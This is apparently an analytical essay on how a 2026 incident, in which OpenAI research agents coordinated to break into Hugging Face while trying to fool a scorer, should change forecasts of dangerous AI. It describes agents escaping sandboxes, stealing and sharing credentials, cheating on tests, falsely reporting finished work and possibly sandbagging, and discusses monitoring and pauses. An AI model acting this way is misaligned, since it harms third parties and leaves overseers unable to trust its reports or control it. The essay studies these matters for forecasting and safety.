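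Broken tasks are therefore an ordinary cause in that they keep happening. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic", but a prosaic problem can still be dangerous. Careless isolation and missing monitors also raise q, the chance that a capable system is dangerous. Someone who blames the attack on poor security has reason to move the danger date later only if they also expect security to improve faster than the agents do. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

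Buckley's reading is a reason to infer less from the attack about the products people use. The agents had reduced safeguards and enormous budgets, so a forecaster shouldn't use their behaviour to estimate how often a customer's coding assistant will attack strangers.

### Did anyone train the models to behave?

Soon after the attack, many people argued that it showed current alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model act as its developer intends, don't work. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who called this argument invalid. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training, since he understood that the company often experiments with models that haven't had it. If so, the attack couldn't show that the training fails. He did not claim that the training would have prevented the attack,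 and he pointed out that released models often cheat too. He worried that people who overclaimed would look foolish when more evidence came out.

Alexander called this a useful reminder but noted that it was a guess. At that point, OpenAI had said only that the models lacked the filters that normally block hacking requests. Those filters are separate from a model's training, so switching them off doesn't show how the model was trained.

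The accounts published in August are consistent with parts of Shlegeris's suspicion but don't settle it. OpenAI says that it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, "among other capabilities". It also says that research workloads often lack the safety filters and "model training" that it uses for released models. It plans to apply its existing alignment techniques to more of its training, which suggests that some training had not used them. None of this establishes that the research model had no alignment training.

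Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI did not build the research model specifically to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, and that it was not a "helpful-only" model, which is one trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. But OpenAI removed from their report some details about how the model was trained and used, so outsiders can't tell how much alignment training it received.

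The strongest evidence that the objection doesn't apply to every case is the behavior of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained for public release. One Sol agent reproduced another agent's exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server. A second Sol agent copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. Sol agents made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack, but we can't tell whether Sol was less inclined to join than other models without knowing how many of the agents OpenAI started were running on each model.

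The incidents at other companies also make it harder to blame one peculiar model. Fiora Starlight, whom Alexander also quotes, argued after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI pushed for technical ability at the expense of a model's values. Starlight suspected that Anthropic had avoided such notorious incidents by paying more attention to values. Anthropic soon announced break-ins by its own models, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial product. These were smaller and showed no coordination between agents, so Starlight may still be right that the companies differ, but this kind of misbehaviour isn't confined to OpenAI.

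Shlegeris's caution applies only to the agents' propensities, not their skill, and a model that refuses fewer requests may give a better idea of what AI can do. Beth Barnes of METR, also quoted by Alexander, praised OpenAI for testing such models, since a company could easily avoid the risk by testing only models that refuse and then reporting no worrying ability.

Even with that caution, the July attack still matters to a forecast of danger. If the research model had no alignment training, the attack would be evidence that companies run very capable models without it, inside systems that those models can escape from, though not that alignment training fails. A forecaster who had assumed that every powerful model would receive full alignment training before anyone let it use tools would still have to raise q. That correction might be temporary, because companies can extend alignment training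 to research models much more easily than they can invent a better kind.

### How much comfort is there in small harm?

The agents caused Hugging Face a lot of work, but nobody died, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users rely on. As Alexander understood him, the economist Tyler Cowen took the mildness of this first real case as a reason to think that the danger isn't so bad.

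Alexander replied with two analogies. A cancer's first symptom may be only a slight cough, but the disease gets worse, like the hurricane in an earlier section. If the first bomb dropped on Pearl Harbor had landed on an empty part of a ship, it would have been wrong to conclude that the attack was harmless, because later bombs could still kill people. Alexander thinks both patterns could apply to AI, since models keep improving and there will be many more incidents.

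Alexander also accused Cowen of accepting a flattering story that GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, had protected Hugging Face. According to Alexander, the company used the model to analyse the attack afterwards. The difference matters because a successful AI defence would be a reason for optimism about safeguards. But Alexander overstated the attackers' success by saying that they got everything they wanted and left. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining ones on 13 July. The company says it detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools.

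Cowen returned to the subject in a September column. In an introduction to it, Cowen wrote that some people were reacting "in very dramatic fashion" and mentioned a commentator worried about a takeover "within months" (reproduced in Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If Cowen meant Cotra, the remark repeats a misreading that Cotra had tried to correct two days earlier.

The damage was small compared with what the agents could have done. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to holding administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. The limited harm is therefore almost no reason to doubt the agents' capability.

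The agents' behavior does give some evidence about their propensities. They were looking for information about a scorer, and wrecking Hugging Face wouldn't have helped them get it. A few also showed restraint. One agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete the company's servers. It declined on ethical grounds to use the key that way, though it kept using credentials it had no right to. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset through a hacked service and asked the other agents for consent. One of them told it not to, because that would be "social engineering", which means manipulating a person to gain access.

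These are reasons to think the agents were not trying to cause destruction, but they would be more reassuring if the agents' narrow aim were certain to stay narrow. An agent might have behaved differently if it had needed to disable a server to pass its test, or if its task had rewarded it for gaining money or influence. Luck may also have played a part, since most of the agents stopped early on 12 July and nobody has explained why.

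Cowen and Alexander disagree partly about how much one mild case should count. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that misbehaving agents are seriously dangerous, in which case each incident has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If they are not seriously dangerous, that chance is zero. One mild incident then lowers the forecaster's 20% to about 19%. Cowen, as Alexander presents him, would be right that the estimate should fall, and Alexander would be right that it should fall very little.

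Thirty mild incidents would substantially lower the same forecast, to about 5%, but only if the incidents were independent, which many of those in 2026 were not, and if the chance of serious harm stayed at 5% as agents improved. Haggstrom criticizes people who feel reassured by the lack of a disaster for assuming the chance will stay the same. Haggstrom writes that, as far as anyone knows, the models haven't yet hacked hospitals, banks or nuclear weapons systems, but that this is no guide to how long it will be before they do.

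The International AI Safety Report, published before the summer's incidents, considered it unclear whether the cases known at the time foreshadowed worse ones. The summer's incidents were more serious than those cases, so a forecaster can no longer say that misbehaviour has appeared only in artificial tests. But a break-in at a real company, though more serious than a blackmail email in a simulation, is still far from a loss of control that people can't reverse.

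## The case that misalignment makes timelines longer

Misaligned agents could delay dangerous AI. Companies increasingly use their current models to develop the next ones, and an agent that cheats or hides poor work is less useful for that work. Incidents involving misaligned agents also give companies and governments a reason to slow down. A forecaster could therefore accept the accounts of the July attack in full and still move their estimate to a later date.

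### Agents that look more useful than they are

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described using agents for difficult research. Greenblatt found that they oversold their work, played down problems, and often stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they also cheated, usually without making this clear in their reports.

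These faults appeared mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary software engineering, and on tasks whose results a program couldn't easily check. Greenblatt often let agents run on their own for a long time, and he thinks people who closely supervise an agent on routine coding would see much less of this. He mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but he expected most of his observations to apply to other companies' models.

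In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent described the leftover functions as a way of keeping the program compatible with older code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

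In another case, several agents had tried to get the highest score on the same problem, and Greenblatt asked a model to merge their approaches. One of the approaches was blatant cheating. The model reported this as soon as he asked, but not before, and he had already wasted time having it tune the combination.

Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the agents for appearing to succeed on tasks that the company couldn't grade well. He doesn't think they were pursuing a plan of their own. He also says he can't always tell misalignment from lack of ability, so some of these failures may not be misalignment.

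Either way, the faults took up his time. He gave the agents a checklist to complete before stopping and made them confirm that they had completed it, but their confirmations were sometimes false. He added separate AI reviewers, but the agents' reports often misled them. He estimates that measures designed for the particular problem fixed about 80% of one fault and 50% of a related one, but they also slowed the work.

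OpenAI has lost research time to misbehaviour too. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways when staff began using it. The company's tests had missed these failures, so it paused access to the model and built new tests based on what it had learnt.

### When alignment becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a task takes an engineer ten hours. An agent can do it in one, but the engineer can't trust the result and needs two more hours to check it, so the task takes three hours. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the total falls only to two hours and six minutes. If the agent instead stays at its original speed but becomes trustworthy enough to halve the checking time, the total falls to two hours. As agents get faster, checking takes up a larger share of the total time.

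Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, finds it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the bottleneck that delays the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. Epistemics here means roughly how well a model judges what is true, including whether its own work is good.

The project estimates the date partly by extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. Halstead adds the caveat that bad judgement and misalignment have been holding uplift down all along, so the past trend should already include them. The trend would mislead a forecaster only if alignment improves more slowly than technical skill and the two are gross complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other.

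To see why both conditions matter, suppose technical skill T doubles every four months and alignment A doubles every twelve, with both at 1 today. Usefulness might be their geometric mean, √(TA), in which case a given percentage rise in T has the same percentage effect on usefulness at any level of A. Or it might be their harmonic mean, 2/(1/T + 1/A), which makes T and A gross complements, so usefulness depends mostly on whichever is lower.

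| | A year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill, T | 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Alignment, A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Usefulness, geometric mean | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Usefulness, harmonic mean | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

With the geometric mean, usefulness quadruples every year, so extrapolating past growth gives the right answer even if you ignore alignment. With the harmonic mean, usefulness rose fivefold last year but will rise only 3.2-fold this year and about 2.4-fold next year. If the Automated Coder requires usefulness to grow twentyfold from today, extrapolating last year's growth puts it 22 months away, but it will take about 40 months. By then, further gains in skill would hardly help, because the harmonic mean can never be more than twice A, however large T becomes.

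Nobody has measured A, and it may not be a single quantity. The evidence from 2026 also doesn't show a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Misalignment evidently hadn't prevented that. But this is only moderate evidence against a bottleneck. As the table shows, if skill and alignment are complements, growth is fast until skill overtakes alignment, so past data give little warning of a slowdown.

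Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 only modestly, to 60%, and the possible bottleneck was just one of several reasons.

### Which faults companies will fix

One objection is that companies will fix whatever makes their agents less useful. A coding agent that leaves a job half done annoys customers and slows down the company's own researchers. Greenblatt largely accepts this objection for faults that are easy to notice. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone, on tasks about as hard for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. If he is right, much of the delay from these faults could be temporary.

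He is more sceptical that commercial pressure will fix faults that are hard to measure, and he expects similar misalignment to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what counts as good work. Commercial pressure doesn't always fix visible faults either. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. That rate was similar to those of earlier models, although Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic had been trying to reduce it.

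The faults that remain after fixes may be the ones that matter most for safety, as in Cotra's warning about failures that a company cannot see. Greenblatt points out that a model hiding its aims to gain power later might cheat in training, where cheating is rewarded, but behave well where anyone would notice. If a company fixed only the visible faults, those faults would no longer slow research and the Automated Coder would arrive sooner, but the hidden misalignment would remain. A forecaster who had chosen a later date for dangerous AI because agents were unreliable would then have to move it earlier again.

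Companies could also fix the faults for some kinds of research but not others. They can often test a change to training by running it and measuring whether efficiency improves. Checking whether an alignment method will work on a system more capable than any that exists is much harder. Greenblatt therefore expects poor work disguised as good work to hold back safety research more than capabilities research, and expects this difference to grow as models improve. Capabilities research could then speed up again while safety research remained stuck.

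Even a lasting bottleneck wouldn't necessarily delay every dangerous capability. Greenblatt notes that if misalignment makes agents less useful, a company needs a more capable model to get the same useful work. Suppose misalignment delays the Automated Coder by a year while technical skill keeps doubling every four months. The model that qualifies will be eight times as skilled as the one that would have qualified without the delay, and some of that skill may be in hacking. The bottleneck therefore delays catastrophes that require automated AI research, but not those that a very good hacker could cause without such research.

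### Pauses and proposals in 2026

Misbehaviour can also delay AI because people react to it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then gradually restored these uses. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller ones continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

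Another pause followed in September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run on 20 September found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped that run and later halted all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

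*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement could delay every new model a little, even without another incident.

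People have proposed longer delays. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment, though he didn't want to halt training.

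On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, but called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh reported in *AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

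The bills in Congress would do less to slow development. In June Josh Gottheimer was preparing one to require testing of frontier models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, but the tests would delay a model only for as long as they take. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that by August lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce the AI Kill Switch bill, which would not delay anything until somebody used the switch.

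Misalignment was not the only cause of these delays. OpenAI attributed its August measures to both the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking skills. Amodei gave the acceleration in AI progress as his first reason for slowing down and the attack as his second. Some of the delay would probably have happened even if every agent had followed its instructions.

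### How much time the delays add

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. The delay to its progress may have been shorter, since researchers could keep designing experiments and new chips could keep arriving while training stopped. It may also have been longer, because the largest run was on hold for more than two weeks and some other work had to wait for more secure systems. A reasonable guess is that the pauses delayed the company by a few weeks to a few months.

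OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. If the company's computing power doubled every year and all of it needed monitoring, the company would be about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. That delay would not grow over time, because monitoring reduces the amount of useful computing power but not its growth rate.

Requiring a wait for every new model would add up to a longer delay. If dangerous AI is six generations away and generations normally come four months apart, it is due in two years. A 14-day wait in each generation would add 84 days, while the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The latter is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and much longer than any delay a company has accepted. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with help from older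 models during the wait.

### Would competitors fill the gap?

The capability date is when the first developer reaches the dangerous capability. Suppose one company would develop it in 24 months and its closest rival in 27. If the leader waits six months, the rival develops it first, and the capability date comes only three months later. The delay could be smaller still if customers and researchers left the leader for the rival.

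OpenAI makes a similar argument for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can fall behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A leading company that asks everyone to slow down may be sincere and still benefit from keeping its lead. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September proposal, but that doesn't oblige anyone to wait.

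OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, which matters more than if only one had. If the two leading companies each lose six weeks, neither can make up for the other's delay, so dangerous AI arrives six weeks later unless a third company is close behind.

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about four months behind on a combined measure of capability, and suspects that the real gap is larger. If American companies waited a year and Chinese ones kept going at the same speed, the capability date would move back by roughly that gap, not by a year. Chinese companies might slow somewhat if they had fewer American advances to learn from.

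*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer, which is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for that purpose. But the US government would have to cooperate, and Condon reported that President Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Trump had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, which is easier than agreeing to slow down.

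Amodei's argument also shows how an incident can both shorten and lengthen timelines. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September, a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wants to slow development partly because he thinks the danger is that close. If enough people act on such a forecast, they may prevent it from coming true.

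### Forecasts that assume maximum speed

The AI Futures Project now bases its published dates on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. It leaves out pauses, waiting periods and new laws because it thinks its forecasts are more informative without a guess about how much society will slow progress. An incident that makes governments much more likely to intervene therefore needn't change the project's dates.

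The earlier forecaster gave the dangerous capability a 30% chance of existing by 2028 and a 60% chance by 2030. If those figures assume maximum speed and the probability rises evenly between the two dates, the chance by 2029 is 45%. A one-year delay would make that the chance by 2030. If the forecaster sees a 20% chance that society delays AI by a year, the overall chance by 2030 is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%. If an incident raises the chance of that delay to 50%, the overall chance falls to 52.5%, while the maximum-speed forecast remains at 60%.

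The assumption doesn't exclude Halstead's bottleneck. If agents are too unreliable to automate coding, that limits what is technically feasible, even for a company that ignores safety.

Other delays are harder to classify. Even a company trying to go as fast as possible would have stopped to repair the internal service that OpenAI's agents disabled in early July. But OpenAI chose to keep its models idle in September while it tested its defences, and a more reckless company might have restarted sooner. Much of the new monitoring falls in between, because it protects the public and also stops agents from wrecking the company's own research.

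## What misbehaviour shows about capability, and how it distorts the measurements

Much of the disagreement so far depends on whether misbehaviour is evidence of ability. In one sense it always is, because an agent that does something must be able to do it. But this shows only the minimum an agent can do, and a forecaster learns something about capability only if that minimum is higher than the ability people already knew about.

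The blackmail in Anthropic's staged tests required little capability. The model had to notice that it had leverage over somebody and write a threatening message, which language models could already do easily. The real break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July needed more skill, but mostly the kind needed to get past a weak password. Both findings were about whether models would do such things. The attack on Hugging Face may be better evidence of capability, since it took days of work and exploited several previously unknown flaws.

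### How much of the July attack was new

The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models' skill should not have surprised anyone, though the details would have been hard to predict. Several hacking benchmarks had already shown that the best models could find flaws in real software and combine them to break into realistic systems. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a task AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. The security company Irregular had seen Sol find previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices while it worked on a benchmark.

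Epoch AI's index of hacking ability showed both models far above the earlier trend. A forecaster who relied on that trend had reason to revise their estimates in 2026, but could have done so from the test results before the attack.

This is easier to say afterwards than to forecast. Epoch AI was also writing five weeks before the public learnt that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages. The benchmarks it cites are evidence that a model could carry out such an intrusion, but much weaker evidence of what a large group of agents would do together.

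A large group of agents can do things that its members almost never do in tests, even if no member is more skilled than its test results indicate. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a system. If a test runs the agent six times, the chance of at least one success is about 0.6%. If 1,200 agents try independently, that chance rises to about 70%, and an agent that succeeds can share its method with all the others on a message board. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so the real advantage would be smaller.

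The July agents shared what they found. One agent discovered 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Another confirmed that a flaw would let it run commands on Hugging Face's servers, but didn't run any. Soon afterwards, an agent used the same flaw to run commands there. But not every step depended on a lucky find. On 9 July, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox.

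The agents also divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. They conclude that the agents' projects to fool the scorer reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

It's less clear that the break-in itself needed cooperation. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions at Hugging Face to a single agent running the research model, although agents shared credentials and methods throughout. That fits Epoch AI's argument fairly well. Coordination was the newest part of the incident, but it probably did more to widen the attack than to make it possible.

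OpenAI also says that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so forecasters who base their timelines on how fast models are growing have no reason to change them because of the attack. The attack is a reason to change forecasts that assumed useful cooperation among hundreds of agents was years away, particularly if those forecasts depend on AI systems running large research projects.

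### Was the "Critical" threshold already behind us?

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches Critical, the highest level for hacking, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

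OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated Sol High, one level below Critical. Two weeks later, critics told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack seemed to meet the definition of Critical. A lawyer at Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, said it "looks awfully like" the model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the model met them on a plain reading, because it had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack, and combined several previously unknown flaws.

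The attack doesn't clearly meet the first condition, since the agents broke into a handful of systems and the definition requires many. It comes closer to meeting the second, because nobody had given the agents even a general goal of attacking Hugging Face, and they worked out how to do it themselves. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the definition's wording and counts against the objection that Hugging Face was an unusually exposed target.

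A stronger objection is that the framework classifies models, but a group of agents carried out this attack. If no single agent could have done it, the model might fall below the threshold even though 1,200 copies working together would meet it. That would be a good reason to change the definition, because an attack does the same damage however many agents carry it out.

OpenAI concluded that a model had reached the Critical level in a different way. By mid-August, it could not rule out from preliminary tests that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws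 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this test, Astra did much better than Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has placed at this level, so it evidently did not place the research model there. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. One of the intrusions at OpenAI on 19 July involved a different unreleased model, which belonged to the same family but which OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages.

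The dispute changes a forecaster's dates by only about seven weeks. The critics' view implies that AI reached the Critical level by 11 July, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, while on OpenAI's account the public learnt on 1 September that a model had reached it. Either way, someone who had expected this capability in the middle of 2027 was wrong by most of a year. They need to correct their view of what AI can already do, but it doesn't follow that they should bring every later milestone forward by the same amount. Epoch AI's index suggests that hacking ability had jumped ahead of its own trend, so it may be a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

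Astra's results also show why misbehaviour is a bad measure of capability. After the attack, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting ways to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to use them in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios. If the new version defines Critical differently, later announcements that a model has reached that level may not be comparable with this one.

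### How METR scores a model that cheats

Misbehaviour can also affect timelines by distorting the measurements behind them. Many forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually runs it six times on each. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human expert. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

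METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. As it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the runs' scores. METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Smith's gentic.news article about an earlier model, GPT-5.4.

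Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 67% if the evaluator throws out the runs with cheating, since four of the remaining six are successes. None of these is necessarily the rate the agent would achieve if it always tried to do the task properly. If it could have solved the task in two of the four runs where it cheated, that rate would be 60%.

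Excluding the runs in which an agent cheated makes it look more capable than it is. Agents tend to cheat on the hardest tasks, as OpenAI's did in July, so the remaining tasks are easier on average.

How to score runs in which an agent cheats depends on what is being forecast. According to a METR note (2026), the time horizon measures the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent that steals the answer to a 40-hour programming task hasn't replaced any of that labour, so a forecast of automated research should not count it as a success.

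An agent that steals the answer to a programming task may still show skill at hacking. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If a human expert would need two hours to steal the answer to a 40-hour programming task, the agent has shown that it can do a two-hour hacking task. That result is more useful for forecasting dangerous hacking than recording a failure or crediting the agent with 40 hours of programming.

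### From 11 hours to more than 270

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) on 26 June, less than two weeks before the agents began the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. eWeek (2026) reported that METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Tabbit (2026) also lists an estimate of 71 hours, based on a third way of treating the cheating.

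The capability date depends only on the ratio of the dangerous level to today's level, so multiplying the estimate of today's level by k has the same effect as dividing the dangerous level by k. Either change brings the date forward by d × log₂(k) months, where d is the doubling time in months. Here k is at least 270/11.3, or about 24, which is 4.6 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the choice of rule changes the forecast by at least 18 months.

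The table applies this to a forecaster who expects a dangerous capability when the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The threshold is invented, but any threshold the model had not yet reached would give the same gap between the rows.

| How cheating counts | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval | Time from June 2026 until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30 months |
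| Third treatment | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 19 months |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None listed | Less than 12 months |

If a forecaster set the danger threshold lower, at a month of full-time work (about 167 hours), AI agents would be more than a year from reaching it under the first rule but would already have reached it under the last.

These dates are very uncertain. METR does not regard any of its estimates for Sol as reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. It considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to show where a model's success rate would fall to 50%. Even the interval for the lowest estimate spans three doublings, which corresponds to a one-year range in the forecast date. The interval for the third treatment spans almost ten doublings,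 or more than three years.

This uncertainty also comes from the benchmark itself. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and explained that the benchmark was nearly saturated. The rule for handling cheating adds a separate problem that more runs of the same tasks would not solve. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, the revised estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within their old intervals, but changing only the rule for handling cheating multiplied Sol's estimate by at least 24.

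The rate of cheating can also change when ability does not. METR believes that the instructions its testing software gives a model can affect how often the model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore give the same model the same tasks, apply the same scoring rule, and get different time horizons because they worded their instructions differently.

So far the calculation has assumed that the doubling time is right, but forecasters estimate the doubling time from the same data. If cheating inflated every model's measured horizon by the same factor, the trend would have the right slope and only the estimate of today's level would be wrong. If newer models cheat more, the trend is also too steep. Suppose real ability grows eightfold in a year, while the inflation from cheating grows from nothing to a factor of 24. The measured horizon then grows 192-fold, and its doubling time appears to be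 1.6 months instead of four. Somebody who extrapolated from 270 hours at that rate would expect 2,000 hours within five months.

Counting cheating as failure can instead understate a model's ability and how fast it is growing. If ability grows eightfold in a year but the model now cheats on many tasks it could have solved, its measured horizon might grow only fourfold, giving a doubling time of six months instead of four. If Sol's true horizon were twice the measured 11.3 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 26 months at the true rate, but a forecaster using the measured level and trend would expect 45. The stricter rule is still better for forecasting automation, because it counts work the model actually did. Its result is best treated as a cautious estimate of ability, and only if the evaluators caught most of the cheating.

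METR has since used other tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), it chose five tasks, including a version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Checking for cheating by hand is more practical on five tasks than on a hundred, but five tasks can't easily replace a trend that goes back to 2019. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

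### When a score is too low

A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make the capability date look later than it is. If a model showed only half of its true time horizon, the forecast would be too late by one doubling time, or four months.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it checked whether the model was strategically underperforming. It had an AI model review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 probably was not, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model, to reduce the risk of misleading results. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without some of its restrictions.

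Reading a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing only if the model writes it down. OpenAI found the July agents "highly explicit" in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scorer. That is encouraging, though a model hiding its ability from people might be more careful about what it wrote.

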